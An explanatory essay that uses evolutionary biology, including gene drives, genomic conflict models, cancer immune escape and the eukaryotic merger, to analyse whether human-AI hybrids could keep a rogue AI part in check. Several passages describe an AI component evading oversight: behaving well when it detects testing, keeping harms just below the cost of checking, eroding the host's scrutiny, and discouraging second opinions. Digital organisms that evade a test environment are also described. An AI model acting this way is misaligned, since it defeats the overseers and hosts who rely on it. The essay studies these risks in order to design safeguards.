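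Resistance to gene drives, selfish genetic elements that get into more than their share of offspring, evolves over the same range of times. *Ancient gene drives* (Price, Verspoor and Wedell, 2019) describes one called Paris in the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*. Over two decades, it spread from southeast Africa as far as Egypt and left populations with too few males. Suppressors followed only years behind and restored the sex ratio. Resistance to artificial gene drives has appeared in the laboratory in as little as one generation.

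The related fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* has a drive more than a million years old, and nobody has found a suppressor for it. Males that carry the drive father only daughters. In some places, up to about 30 per cent of the relevant chromosomes carry it, and its distribution across the United States has hardly changed in 80 years. The species has a huge population and several generations a year, and it has suppressed a different, younger drive. Harm alone does not explain the difference either. In *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, Scott and West (2019) predict that more harmful elements are suppressed faster, but the old drive is harmful and still has no known suppressor.

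Price and colleagues suggest, without direct evidence, that the old drive has survived many rounds of suppression and evolved a counter to each. It lies in a stretch of more than 2,100 genes that are inherited together, so it could keep these counters. A tumour can't pass on its improvements because it dies with its host. If they are right, a long evolutionary history can help the rogue part more than the whole.

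General machinery such as gene silencing, programmed cell death and an immune system takes a very long time to evolve, but organisms that have it can direct it at a new threat quickly. Fruit flies could silence the P element, a transposable element, within decades because they already had the machinery and only had to make it recognise a new target. A hybrid would lack both the machinery and the long history, but if engineers could build the machinery, the lack of history would not prevent the hybrid from responding to new threats.

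### Trial and error inside one lifetime

The immune system shows how a slow-breeding animal can respond to fast-changing threats. Many bacteria can divide in less than an hour, while a human generation takes 25 to 30 years. If people could adapt to new infections only through natural selection, they would always adapt far too slowly to keep up.

Instead, each person's body runs a much faster version of the same process. White blood cells called B cells make antibodies, proteins that stick to foreign material. As a B cell develops, it cuts and joins segments of its antibody genes partly at random, so different cells make different antibodies. The body destroys or disables many of the cells whose antibodies bind to its own tissues. When a microbe arrives, the few B cells whose antibodies fit it multiply. Their antibody genes then mutate at roughly a million times the usual rate, and cells with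 better-fitting antibodies are more likely to survive. After a few weeks, the antibodies bind much more tightly, and some of the cells remain for years and can respond if the microbe returns.

Like evolution, this process works by variation and selection, but the failures are cells rather than people. The ancestors of jawed vertebrates evolved the system about 500 million years ago, and it can respond to microbes that none of them ever encountered. It is therefore the most encouraging precedent for a hybrid, which could have a built-in process that keeps learning to recognise new kinds of bad behaviour.

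But the immune system has two advantages here. A B cell gets a quick and fairly reliable sign of success, because its antibody either binds well or does not. Microbes also differ chemically from the body. Tumour cells are much harder to recognise because they come from the body itself. A rogue AI component would pose a similar problem, since it would mostly behave like a loyal one. If it gave honest advice about everything except its own replacement, a system that learned from its ordinary behaviour would find few signs that it was rogue.

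### How fast the AI would change

A hybrid's defences would have to respond to AI systems that change within months. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter measure, which requires success 80 per cent of the time. At these rates, the length would grow about 7-fold to 17-fold in a year. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the current pace is hard to measure for the most capable models.

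These figures measure ability at particular kinds of task, mostly in software, not how often a system goes rogue, but they give a sense of how much faster AI changes than humans evolve. If a maker replaced its AI component every four months, a host who received an implant at 30 would have had 15 versions by 35. Five years is too short for natural selection among human hosts to have any effect.

The AI would also inherit improvements, as the old fly drive may have done, because its maker builds each version from the code, data and methods behind the last one. If one version happened to hold its host's attention in a way that got past the existing checks, later versions could do the same.

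### Testing in place of evolution

In place of evolutionary time, engineers can design the defences in advance and test many versions before anyone depends on them. This has large advantages over natural selection. An engineer can prepare for a failure that has never happened, whereas selection cannot favour a defence until the threat exists. The Samoan butterflies went about 400 generations without a suppressor, but an engineer who understood the problem could start on a solution the same day. An engineer can also make several changes that help only in combination, and install them in every hybrid at once.

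Natural selection has little effect on diseases of old age, but an engineer can give an 80-year-old host the same protection as a 25-year-old. Evolution can also lose defences that are no longer needed. Erten, Tollis and Kokko (2025), in *Shrinking to bird size with dinosaur-level cancer defences*, simulated 240 million years of evolution as the dinosaur ancestors of birds became smaller. Cancer defences decayed when mutations were common enough and the defences were a burden to maintain. A company could keep an unused safeguard indefinitely, if it was willing to pay for it.

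Engineers could also create failures on purpose. For example, they could train an AI component to steer a simulated host towards a product, then check whether the safeguards caught it. Thousands of these trials could run in a day without injuring anyone. A vaccine similarly exposes the immune system to a harmless form of a microbe before the real one arrives.

Testing would work best against failures that engineers had already thought of. Evolution's record consists of real deaths, including deaths from causes nobody would have predicted. Hybrids have no such record because none exist, and the first ones would build one slowly. Suppose 30 people used the same version for four months, or ten years of use in total, and nothing went seriously wrong. A standard rule for rare events would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about three divided by ten, or 0.3 failures per person per year.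 Each host could therefore still have a serious failure every three or four years on average.

Simulation can supply far more cases. By the same rule, 10,000 tests without a failure would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.03 per cent. But an AI component that took part in 100 decisions a day would take part in 36,500 a year, and up to about 11 of those could go wrong. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the host's real decisions. If the simulated host never grieves or falls out with her sister, the tests would reveal little about how the component behaves when a real host does.

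Slow harms are particularly hard to test for. If an AI component gradually made its host more dependent on it, the damage might take ten years to notice, and the maker might have released thirty newer versions by then. Early testing would not have revealed the problem, much as natural selection barely acts against cancers that strike after an organism has reproduced. Simulating ten years of use would help only if engineers knew how such a device changes a person over that time, and nobody has had one for that long.

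Frequent replacement also makes old results less useful. The Samoan suppressor worked because the bacterium it acted on changed little from one generation to the next. If a new version of an AI component behaves differently, ten years of safe use of the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one. The maker could repeat the tests, but tests designed around the old version's failures may not cover the new version's. Changing the component less often would give hosts more time to find its faults, but they would live with those faults for longer and go without improvements that competitors' customers had.

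Testing can also become less reliable when a maker keeps only the versions that pass, because this selects for whatever makes them pass. OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research reported in 2025 that some AI models misbehaved less when they recognised that they were being tested. If the makers of hybrids could not hide their tests, they would sometimes keep a version because it was good at recognising when it was being tested.

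## The balance of power between a rogue part and the rest

Recognising a rogue part helps only if something can then stop it. In an organism, a rogue gene or cell is one among a great many, and it usually loses. A hybrid has only two parts, and the AI may be far more capable than the host. How much this matters depends on why rogue parts lose in organisms, and in particular on whether they lose because the parts are roughly equal in power.

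### Leigh's parliament of genes

The biologist Egbert Leigh gave the classic explanation in his 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*. A selfish genetic element benefits itself and the few genes that reach the next generation by the same route. If it harms the organism, it also harms nearly all the other genes, so a mutation in any of them that suppresses the element will tend to spread. Leigh expected these other genes to win because they are far more numerous. He compared the genome to a parliament. In a later paper, *How does selection reconcile individual advantage with the good of the group?* (Leigh, 1977), he called the few genes that gain a "cabal" and the many that lose the "commonwealth".

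For example, a Y chromosome that stopped a father from having daughters could spread, because he passes it only to his sons. Most of his other genes can be passed on through either sex, and they do worse if males become so common that many never find a mate.

The number of genes that would benefit from suppressing a rogue element matters because a suppressor can arise at many places in the genome, and one is often enough. Suppose each of these genes has a one-in-a-billion chance per generation of giving rise to a suppressor. The average wait is then 100 million generations if ten genes would benefit, but only 50,000 generations if 20,000 would.

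### When a suppressor spreads

Scott and West turned Leigh's argument into a mathematical model. They consider a distorter, an element that gains by shifting some trait of the organism, such as its proportion of sons, by an amount k away from the organism's optimum. The distorter reaches more than half of a carrier's offspring, but it reduces the carrier's total number of offspring by a fraction c_trait. A suppressor cancels the shift but reduces the number of offspring by a fraction c_sup.

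Once every member of the population carries the distorter, an individual without the suppressor leaves 1 − c_trait times the normal number of offspring, and one with the suppressor leaves 1 − c_sup. The suppressor therefore spreads if

c_sup < c_trait

Suppression often places little burden on the organism. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, a gene called *Nmy* suppresses a sex-ratio distorter called *Dox* by destroying the RNA copied from *Dox* before the cell makes any protein from it. The burden should therefore not depend on how much damage the distorter would have done.

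Under this condition, weak distorters can last while strong ones disappear. In one of Scott and West's examples, c_trait is half of k and c_sup is 0.1. A distorter with k = 0.1 reduces its carriers' offspring by 5 per cent, which is less than the 10 per cent they would lose by suppressing it, so it persists. A distorter with k = 0.5 reduces their offspring by 25 per cent, so a suppressor spreads.

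A weak distorter may evolve to be stronger, because a version that shifts the trait further can reach more of the offspring. In the same example, selection favours ever stronger distorters, which eventually pass k = 0.2, the threshold at which selection also favours suppression. The distorter then loses its advantage and disappears from the population if the suppressor is active only when the distorter is present. If the suppressor is always active, the distorter can remain in the genome without effect. This would explain why crosses between species sometimes produce skewed sex ratios that neither species shows on its own.

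### How much distortion remains

A suppressor can't spread until it has arisen, and the organism suffers the full distortion in the meantime. To estimate the average over a long period, Scott and West use four more quantities:

- γ is the number of genes or other sites in the genome.
- θ is the fraction of them in the cabal, so 1 − θ is the fraction in the commonwealth.
- ρ_D is the chance, per site in the cabal and per generation, that a new distorter arises.
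- ρ_S is the corresponding chance, per site in the commonwealth, that a suppressor of the current distorter arises.

A new distorter appears every 1/(θγρ_D) generations, and its suppressor arises 1/((1 − θ)γρ_S) generations later. If both spread quickly once they exist, the distortion is k during the wait for the suppressor and 0 for the rest of the cycle. The average is k multiplied by the fraction of time spent waiting:

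kθρ_D / ((1 − θ)ρ_S)

The size of the genome, γ, cancels out, because a larger genome produces distorters and suppressors faster in the same proportion.

Suppose a genome has a million sites, θ is 0.04, and ρ_D and ρ_S are both one in 100 billion. A new distorter appears every 2.5 million generations, and its suppressor follows about 104,000 generations later. Distortion is therefore present about 4 per cent of the time. With k at 0.5, the average distortion is about 0.02.

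Scott and West estimated θ for three real cabals by dividing the number of genes that would gain from a particular distortion by the number in the whole genome. The table combines their estimates with k = 0.5 and equal rates, and adds the largest cabal the model allows.

| Cabal | What it would favour | θ | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y chromosome of a fruit fly | More sons | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
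| Plasmids that move between *E. coli* bacteria | More output of substances that neighbours share | 0.036 | 0.019 |
| X chromosomes and cytoplasmic genes in women | More daughters | 0.04 | 0.021 |
| Half the genome | Any trait | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At θ = 0.5, each suppressor arrives just as the next distorter appears, so the organism is never free of distortion. The result depends as much on the rates at which distorters and suppressors arise as on the size of the cabal. If suppressors were ten times less likely to arise than distorters, a cabal with θ = 0.04 would produce an average distortion of about 0.2 instead of 0.02.

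The formula assumes that one distorter disappears before the next arises. Scott and West also simulated genomes with several distorters at once. Large cabals did better than the formula predicts when each distorter needed its own suppressor and interfered little with the others. Large cabals did worse when each suppressor partly worked against every distorter, and when surplus distorters harmed the organism without adding to the shift. These differences hardly mattered for cabals as small as the real ones.

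### How well the model fits, and what it omits

Evidence from fruit flies mostly supports the model. Across wild populations of *D. simulans*, suppression is stronger where sex-ratio distorters are stronger. Suppression also evolved in laboratory populations of two fruit fly species that carried a distorting X chromosome. In most species with such a chromosome, biologists have found suppressors on both the Y chromosome and the non-sex chromosomes.

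The model leaves out selfish genetic elements that spread without shifting a trait, including many transposable elements and Segregation Distorter, which destroys rival sperm. Scott and West exclude them partly because they do not pull a trait away from its best value. The other reason is that the harm they do to the organism is bad for every gene in it, including the elements themselves, so selection throughout the genome favours reducing that harm. Segregation Distorter can still reduce an organism's fertility even if all its traits are at their best values, so the model's low averages do not estimate the total damage that selfish elements do.

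Scott and West claim only that the usual outcome is little distortion. Their model also covers exceptions in which a large distortion lasts, such as the sex-ratio distorter in *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, which has no known suppressor after more than a million years.

### A mutant cell against the rest of the body

Cancer raises the same problem at the level of cells. A new cancer cell is one among tens of trillions. It has almost the same genome as the cells that police it, so at first it has no abilities that the rest of the body lacks. It can turn on genes that a healthy cell of its type keeps off, and it can acquire new traits by mutation, but it has to acquire them while other cells attack it.

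Organ transplants show what happens when some of this policing weakens. Recipients usually take drugs for the rest of their lives to stop the immune system from destroying the new organ. In 2011, the epidemiologist Eric Engels and colleagues compared the records of 175,732 American transplants with cancer registries. Recipients developed cancer at 2.1 times the expected rate, about 14 cases a year per 1,000 people instead of between six and seven. Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer of the cells that line blood vessels, was about 61 times as common as expected, non-Hodgkin lymphoma 7.5 times and lung cancer twice. Breast and prostate cancer were no more common than expected.

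A virus causes Kaposi sarcoma, and another virus is involved in many of the lymphomas, so part of the increase comes from failing to control infections. Some of the drugs also promote cancer directly, and people who need transplants are often already at higher risk. But the drugs leave other forms of policing in place, such as programmed cell death. The twofold increase therefore doesn't measure how much cancer all forms of policing together prevent.

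In 2003, Scottish doctors reported more direct evidence that an immune system can restrain a tumour. Two people developed melanoma, a skin cancer, after receiving kidneys from the same donor. Surgeons had removed a melanoma from the donor 16 years earlier, and it had apparently not returned. The most likely explanation is that a few cancer cells survived in the donor, whose immune system kept them from growing, then multiplied in the recipients, whose immune systems were weaker.

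### How tumours escape

Immune cells called T cells recognise abnormal cells by the protein fragments displayed on their surface. Some tumour cells stop displaying these fragments, so T cells no longer detect them. Others make a surface protein called PD-L1, which inhibits T cells by binding to their PD-1 receptors. Healthy tissues use the same signal to limit immune attacks on themselves. Tumours can also attract regulatory T cells, which restrain the rest of the immune response.

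Immune policing selects for tumour cells that can evade it, because the cells it fails to kill are the ones that multiply. Vijay Shankaran and colleagues showed this in 2001 by using a chemical to cause tumours in normal mice and in mice that lacked working T and B cells, then transplanting the tumours into other normal mice. All the tumours from normal mice grew, but the new hosts rejected about 40 per cent of those from the immune-deficient mice, where the tumour cells had never had to survive an attack by T cells.

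Outnumbering a tumour's cells doesn't protect the body against this kind of escape. An adult has nearly two trillion immune cells, while a tumour of one cubic centimetre has at most about a billion cells. But only a small fraction of the immune cells can recognise any given tumour, and the tumour can inhibit those that do with PD-L1, one of the body's own signals. Drugs that block PD-1 can restart the attack, and some people with advanced melanoma have lived for more than ten years after treatment. Their T cells were able to kill the tumour once it could no longer inhibit them.

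An AI component might similarly escape its host's control by weakening her inclination to check it, without having to overpower her. People have good reason to stop questioning a friend who has always been right, and an assistant that had been right for years could escape scrutiny in the same way.

### Stronger police instead of equal parts

Some of the most effective policing in nature occurs between partners of very unequal power. Beans, peas and other legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in nodules on their roots. The bacteria convert nitrogen from the air into a form that the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Converting nitrogen takes energy that a bacterium could otherwise spend on reproducing, so rhizobia could gain by converting less. *Sharing the sandbox* (Bruger and Waters, 2015) explains that the plant gives less oxygen and fewer nutrients to bacteria that supply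 too little nitrogen.

Toby Kiers and colleagues tested these sanctions on soybeans in 2003. They replaced the nitrogen around some nodules with argon, which the bacteria cannot use, so that cooperative rhizobia behaved like cheats. Those rhizobia produced about half as many offspring as the ones that could still supply nitrogen. The plant reduced the oxygen supply to the unproductive nodules.

The plant can do this because it controls what the bacteria need. It also has many nodules and can cut off one without losing much nitrogen. The inequality protects the plant because the plant is stronger than the bacteria it polices.

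Unequal strength can also determine which members of a group do the policing. Frank extended his 1996 model to groups in which half the members have slightly more resources than the other half. In his example, a unit of policing costs 0.1, and the average member invests 0.75 units. Members with 7.5 per cent more resources than average invest 1.5 units, while those with 7.5 per cent less invest nothing. Everyone then has the same amount left:

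1.075 − (0.1 × 1.5) = 0.925 − (0.1 × 0) = 0.925

The better-off members put all their extra resources into policing. Frank found this pattern by numerical analysis and did not prove that it holds for larger differences in resources. Still, it suggests that policing does not require members to have equal resources, and that a small inequality is enough for the better-off members to take over policing entirely.

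An enforcer need not be stronger than the part it polices if cheating makes that part vulnerable. Bruger and Waters describe this in the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Its cells release enzymes that digest protein outside the cell, which also feeds neighbours that make no enzymes. The cells' signalling system switches on production of these enzymes, along with cyanide production and cyanide resistance. Some mutants that do not respond to the signal save the resources needed to make the enzymes but also lose the resistance, so the cyanide harms them and they cannot take over completely. An engineer might copy this arrangement by making an AI component's access to the host's accounts depend on the same software that logs its actions, so that disabling the log would also cut off the access.

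These cases show that the first premise of the argument about hybrids misstates the power condition. Organisms need any one violator to be weaker than the combined parts that act against it, but they do not need their parts to be roughly equal. "Weaker" here refers to the abilities that decide the outcome, such as avoiding detection, withstanding sanctions and disabling whatever imposes them. A billion tumour cells can be stronger in this sense than the T cells around them, and a single plant can be stronger than all the bacteria in its roots.

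Parity does help in a group with many members, because it means that no member is strong enough to resist the rest. Suppose that a group has N members and that one of them is m times as strong as each of the others. If the others all act and their strengths add up, they can restrain it when

m < N − 1

In a group of 1,001, a rogue member would have to be at least 1,000 times as strong as each of the others to resist them. In a group of three, twice as strong would be enough. In a group of two, the other member can restrain the rogue only if the rogue is weaker. Large groups have less of an advantage in practice than these numbers suggest, since some members won't notice the violation and others won't act on it.

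In insect colonies, the balance of power may depend on colony size. Frank reports that Francis Ratnieks and Kern Reeve suggested policing works poorly in small colonies because a single worker may be able to dominate her few neighbours and produce sons. In a large colony, no worker can dominate all the others. Andrew Bourke added that more effective policing could lead workers to put less into their own reproduction and more into the colony, which could then grow larger.

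### A hybrid has no majority

A hybrid can meet the refined condition more easily than it could meet parity, because a large difference in ability is harmless as long as it favours the host. Today's speech decoders meet the condition, since they are far less able than their users and have no means of resisting a user who corrects them or switches them off.

The rest of a hybrid is no longer stronger than a rogue part when the AI component exceeds its human host in the abilities that matter for policing. A body can contain a dangerous cell because trillions of others remain healthy, but a hybrid has only two members, so the human has no one else inside it to help her contain a rogue AI.

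A host is also in a worse position than a legume because she has only one AI component to cut off. If she relied on it to speak, work and manage her money, switching it off for a week would hurt her far more than losing one nodule hurts a bean plant. This loss takes the place of c_sup in Scott and West's condition. She would rationally tolerate any harm from the component that was smaller than the loss from stopping it, so she would tolerate more harm as she came to depend on it more.

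Frank's 1996 result also seems less reassuring if the AI has more resources than the host, because it suggests that the AI would do all the policing. This benefits everyone in his model, which assumes that policing divides the group's output fairly, whoever does it. But a real member that controlled the policing might use it to restrain everyone but itself. Frank's 2003 review notes that stronger individuals have more to gain from policing if they control most of the group's reproduction.

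The review also describes domestication, in which a powerful partner represses competition among its subordinates until they can succeed only by helping the partnership. Under the biological definition, the partner with the power is the domesticator, so a dominant AI component would be domesticating its human host, although people tend to imagine the human domesticating the AI.

A deeper problem is that Scott and West's model defines the individual as the majority interest in the genome, so θ can never exceed 0.5. If a cabal grew beyond half the genome, its members would become the commonwealth, and whatever they favoured would count as best for the individual. The model measures majorities by the number of genes and does not account for capability. But if someone applied the definition to a hybrid by counting the decisions each component makes, and the AI made 96 per cent of them, the human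 would be a cabal with θ = 0.04. Her attempts to get her own way would count as distortions, and the AI would be a suppressor when it overruled her.

A defender of merging could reject this definition and say that the host's interests are the hybrid's interests, however little she decides. This is a reasonable moral view, and calling the AI the part that might go rogue already assumes it. But it doesn't give the host any power over the hybrid. In organisms, the majority both defines the whole's interests and enforces them, whereas in a hybrid with a dominant AI, the means of enforcement would belong to the AI even if the host's interests defined the whole's.

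### From populations to one hybrid

Scott and West's equations describe genes spreading through a population over millions of years, so only parts of them apply to a single hybrid. Their comparison of losses does apply, because checking an AI component takes time or money or causes inconvenience, and a host will do it only if she expects it to prevent a greater loss.

However, natural selection has no foresight, so a distorter becomes stronger until suppressing it benefits the rest of the organism. An AI component with goals could anticipate suppression and keep each harm just too small to justify the effort of checking. Suppose checking a recommended purchase takes effort worth £2 to the host, and the component steers her towards products that cost £1 more than they should. Checking any single purchase would waste her time, but after 1,000 purchases she would have lost £1,000. She could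 protect herself by reviewing a large batch at once, but only if she suspected a pattern of overcharging.

The race between new distorters and new suppressors applies too, once inventions take the place of mutations. The formula for average distortion then becomes

k × (time needed to find a counter) / (time between new tactics)

If the AI component found a new way to gain at its host's expense every 100 days, and she took ten days to counter each one, she would be exposed a tenth of the time. If it found a new way every ten days, she would always be exposed. A larger capability gap would probably increase her exposure, since a more capable system could find tactics faster and make them harder to detect. The simulations with several distorters suggest that a general defence against many tactics would help her much more than a separate counter to each one.

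In the model, a distorter has no effect on the rate at which suppressors arise. Tumours violate this assumption when they inhibit T cells, and an AI component could violate it by discouraging its host from getting a second opinion. If a tactic halved the host's daily chance of finding a way to counter it, the tactic would last twice as long on average.

The long-run average is also a poor guide to what would happen to one person. In the earlier example of a genome with θ = 0.04, the average distortion of 0.02 comes from long periods with no distortion and shorter ones at the full 0.5. A species can recover from these shorter periods. For a host who spent 50 years in a hybrid, the same proportion would be about two years at full strength. In that time the component could spend her savings or persuade her to sign away the right to have it removed, and a counter that arrived in the third year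 might be too late to help her.

Most importantly, a suppressor saves a population by spreading through it, and nothing can spread that way inside a single hybrid. If the host has no working defence, no better-defended host replaces her.

Hosts could form a commonwealth with one another, though. Suppose that many people had the same AI component, and that each had a one-in-10,000 chance per month of recognising a tactic it used. A host on her own would wait more than 800 years on average, but among a million hosts, about 100 would recognise the tactic in the first month. Independent checkers, human or AI, could also spot it. The discovery would protect other hosts only if they heard about it and could get the component changed. The company able to change it might be the one that profited from the tactic. Hosts would also lose most of the advantage of numbers if the component used a different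 tactic on each of them, because one host's discovery would not help the others.

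## The eukaryotic cell, in which unrelated partners did merge

A human and an AI system are unrelated, but unrelated partners have merged before. Probably around two billion years ago, an archaeon and a bacterium became a single cell from which every animal, plant and fungus descends. Both were microbes without a nucleus, but their lineages had separated more than a billion years earlier. Their successful merger suggests that a whole can keep its parts in check even when they are unrelated.

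Biologists call the merged cell eukaryotic. Its nucleus derives from the archaeon, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies most of the cell's energy. In an essay for the magazine *Max Planck Research*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) calls the merger "an indisputable fact" because nuclear genes resemble those of living archaea and mitochondrial genes resemble those of living bacteria.

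### How the merger reduced conflict

Rainey thinks the partnership probably began as a loose association and went through a long period of antagonism. Each microbe could still live alone, so either could exploit the other and leave.

The bacterium came to live inside the archaeon, either because the archaeon engulfed it or because the bacterium invaded. This made it harder for the two to separate, and a bacterium that stayed inside could leave descendants only if its host survived long enough to divide.

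The host and its bacteria next came to be inherited together. When the host divided, its daughter cells received some of its bacteria, so a successful pairing could produce more like itself. Hosts whose bacteria supplied energy well left more descendants, and so did those bacteria. Later, the inheritance of mitochondria from only one parent limited competition between mitochondria in the same cell.

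Most of the bacterium's genes then moved to the host or disappeared. When one of the enclosed bacteria died and broke up, fragments of its DNA sometimes ended up in the host's chromosomes. A transferred gene did nothing useful until mutations allowed the host to read it and to label its protein for delivery back to the bacteria. The bacteria could then lose their own copy. Transfer in the other direction was much less likely, because a cell could survive the break-up of one of its many bacteria but not the loss of its own chromosomes.

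Human mitochondria have 37 genes left. Thirteen encode proteins, and the other 24 encode RNA molecules that help make those proteins. The nucleus encodes more than a thousand other proteins that mitochondria need, including the enzyme that copies mitochondrial DNA. A mitochondrion therefore can't reproduce without the nucleus.

A gene that moves to the nucleus is inherited with the host's chromosomes, so in Leigh's terms it has left the cabal and joined the commonwealth. Suppose that each partner started with 3,000 genes. The cabal's share of the genome, θ, would have been 0.5, the highest value that Scott and West's model allows and the one with the most distortion. The 37 genes in human mitochondria are about 0.2 per cent of the total, which gives a θ of about 0.002. This is a rough use of the model, but it suggests that the merger created a large majority where there had been none. Some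 conflict remains, however. For example, mitochondria in some plants stop the plant from making pollen.

### Which steps are in dispute

Biologists disagree about how the bacterium got inside its host. No living archaeon is known to swallow other cells. In 2020, Hiroyuki Imachi and colleagues described an archaeon from the group most closely related to the original host. It lives by exchanging nutrients with other microbes and grows long, thin branches. The team suggested that similar branches once wrapped around the bacterium, but nobody has seen this happen.

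Biologists also don't know whether the bacterium began as prey, a parasite or a trading partner. William Martin and Miklós Müller proposed in 1998 that the archaeon lived on hydrogen that the bacterium gave off as waste. If they are right, the partners had something to gain from each other before either could control the other, whereas a parasite would have needed policing from the start.

Biologists also disagree about when the bacterium arrived. Some think that it arrived early and that its energy made complex cells possible. Others think that the host was already large and complex. If the second group is right, the partners were unequal before they merged, and the history of the cell provides little evidence about a merger between equals.

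The transfer of genes may not have evolved as a defence either. DNA escaped from the bacteria far more easily than it could enter them, so genes might have accumulated in the host by accident. Biologists also do not agree on why 37 genes remain. Their proteins may be hard to move into a mitochondrion, or, as John Allen has argued, the genes may need to be nearby to respond quickly to changes in its energy production.

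The eukaryotic cell shows that unrelated partners can become one individual, but it gives no reason to think they usually do. All known mitochondria seem to descend from one merger, although archaea and bacteria have lived side by side for billions of years.

### Whether AI systems reproduce in Darwin's sense

Natural selection acted on the early eukaryotic cell because its two partners reproduced together. Selection requires that the members of a population vary, leave different numbers of offspring and pass on their differences. Humans meet these conditions. Rainey says that AI systems do not, although people could arrange for them to.

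Today's AI models persist and change without having offspring. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) compares their retraining to Lamarckian inheritance, in which organisms pass on traits they acquired during life, because a company can build an improvement directly into the next version. A company may run a million copies of a model, but the copies are identical and don't reproduce.

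Successive versions of an AI differ, resemble the versions before them and vary in how widely people use them. This is enough for a harmful feature to spread, which is all that going rogue in the transmission sense requires. This process is at best a weak form of Darwinian evolution, because there are few versions and engineers redesign each one.

A merger like the cell's would need the human and the AI component to reproduce as a pair, and a hybrid with a commercial implant would not reproduce that way. If an AI component served its host badly and she had fewer children as a result, those children would get whatever the maker was selling when they grew up, not a copy of her AI. Selection among hybrids could therefore affect which human genes spread but could not improve the AI.

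### Children who inherit their parents' AI

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) proposed a simple way to close this gap. A society could require everyone to have an AI device and to copy its contents to their children's devices. Nobody would have to alter human eggs or sperm. Children would resemble their parents in their genes and their AI, so families in which the two worked well together could leave more descendants. Rainey points out that some parents already give children their old phones with the applications still installed.

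He thinks the device should probably pass from one parent only, as mitochondria do, to avoid conflict between two inherited versions. He also expects people and the AI to become more dependent on each other over time. At the start, the AI would depend completely on people, who could still live without it.

One objection is that the same reasoning would apply to a hammer, which people also inherit and improve. Rainey accepts the similarity but replies that an AI system, unlike a hammer, can learn from its owner and respond during use. He expects this to make people and AI dependent on each other much faster.

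The proposal would partly restore shared reproductive fate, because whatever the AI had learned from a family could spread only if the family had children. But Rainey expects devices and operating systems to keep changing rapidly, so children would inherit only what the AI had learned. The maker could still send the same new feature to every family in one update. Rainey also worries that governments, religious groups or political parties would insert their own goals into what parents pass on.

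Selection would also be slow, since even ten human generations take more than two centuries. The learning Rainey describes could make people depend on AI within one lifetime, but dependence would not show that the AI's interests had come to match theirs.

### Three routes to a combined individual

Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg developed the idea in an opinion article in *PNAS* in September 2025. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reprinted the article's opening, which describes an AI system spread through the world's institutions. The system would advise people and learn from them, and would probably modify its own code, even if it could not reproduce. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) summarises a possible division of labour in which humans would provide reproduction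 and energy and AI would serve as "the informational hub".

In his 2026 paper, Rainey separates three routes by what reproduces.

| Route | Does the AI reproduce? | Does the human-AI pair reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting AI system that many people share | No | No |
| AI lineages that copy themselves and form partnerships with humans | Yes | Possibly |
| AI that parents pass to their children | Through the family | Yes |

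A shared system could influence who has children without becoming part of a new individual. Rainey describes a borderline case in which institutions allow people to reproduce only in conjunction with a particular AI system. Even then, the AI would persist while only the humans reproduced.

AI lineages that copied themselves would most closely resemble the ancestors of the eukaryotic cell, because both partners would have had their own descendants before joining. Rainey acknowledges that the interests of such AI lineages might diverge from ours, so the partnership would need policing, sanctions or a choice of partners. Self-copying AI therefore brings back the problem that merging was meant to solve.

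Research on simple self-copying programs suggests how hard policing could be. Rainey recounts an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop faster-copying mutants from taking over. Ofria moved each mutant to a separate test environment, measured its copying speed and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The programs soon evolved to detect the test environment, pause copying there and resume after he returned them. When he varied the test environment at random, other mutants evolved to hedge their bets. These programs were far simpler than an AI model, and nobody had designed them to deceive.

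Rainey considers inherited AI the clearest candidate for a new individual. He calls such a change "autogenic" because people would have produced the new part, whereas the eukaryotic cell's ancestors came from separate lineages. Transmissible cancers also began as part of an organism, but a part that breaks away need not remain a parasite. In experiments with bacteria, mutants that exploited a group sometimes became its means of reproduction, like eggs or sperm. A whole can therefore end a conflict by giving the rogue part a role, though that role may be powerful.

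*When does a tool become part of an individual?* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2026) stresses that the paper sets out conditions and does not predict that humans and AI will meet them. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue containing the 2023 proposal, places that proposal in a line of enquiry that is "more speculative" than the others.

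The implants that companies are developing fit none of these routes to a combined individual. Their AI comes from a company that can give the same model to many people, so it most resembles the shared system, which does not produce a reproducing pair. Someone who cites the eukaryotic cell to support merging with AI is relying on a kind of inheritance that these products lack.

### Red and green bacteria

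To show that outside rules can hold two partners together, Rainey reports an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell. They used two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differed only in their fluorescent protein, which was red in one and green in the other. An even mixture looked yellow.

Rogers and McConnell put even mixtures into 60 wells of a plastic plate. Every 48 hours, they kept the 30 communities closest to an even mixture and discarded the rest. They started two new communities from each survivor, each with a sample of about 100 cells, which brought the number back to 60. They repeated this for 35 cycles, or ten weeks. In a control, they chose the 30 survivors at random.

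The green strain grew faster and displaced the red one in the control, but both survived in the communities selected for their colour. Selection among groups therefore protected the slower-growing strain from the faster one.

How far this protection extends depends on how unequal the partners are. Suppose green leaves 1.2 times as many descendants as red in each cycle. Without selection for colour, an even mixture would reach nearly 600 green to 1 red after 35 cycles. After a single cycle, it would be only about 55 per cent green. The proportion in a sample of 100 cells typically varies by about five percentage points, so roughly one sample in five would be at least half red by chance. Selection could keep the communities that grew from those samples.

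Now suppose that the green strain leaves ten times as many descendants as the other. After one cycle, the community would be 91 per cent green, and almost no sample of 100 cells would be close to even. There would be no balanced communities to select until a mutation changed how the strains affected each other. An AI component far more capable than its host might create the same difficulty, because people can't select balanced hybrids if none exist.

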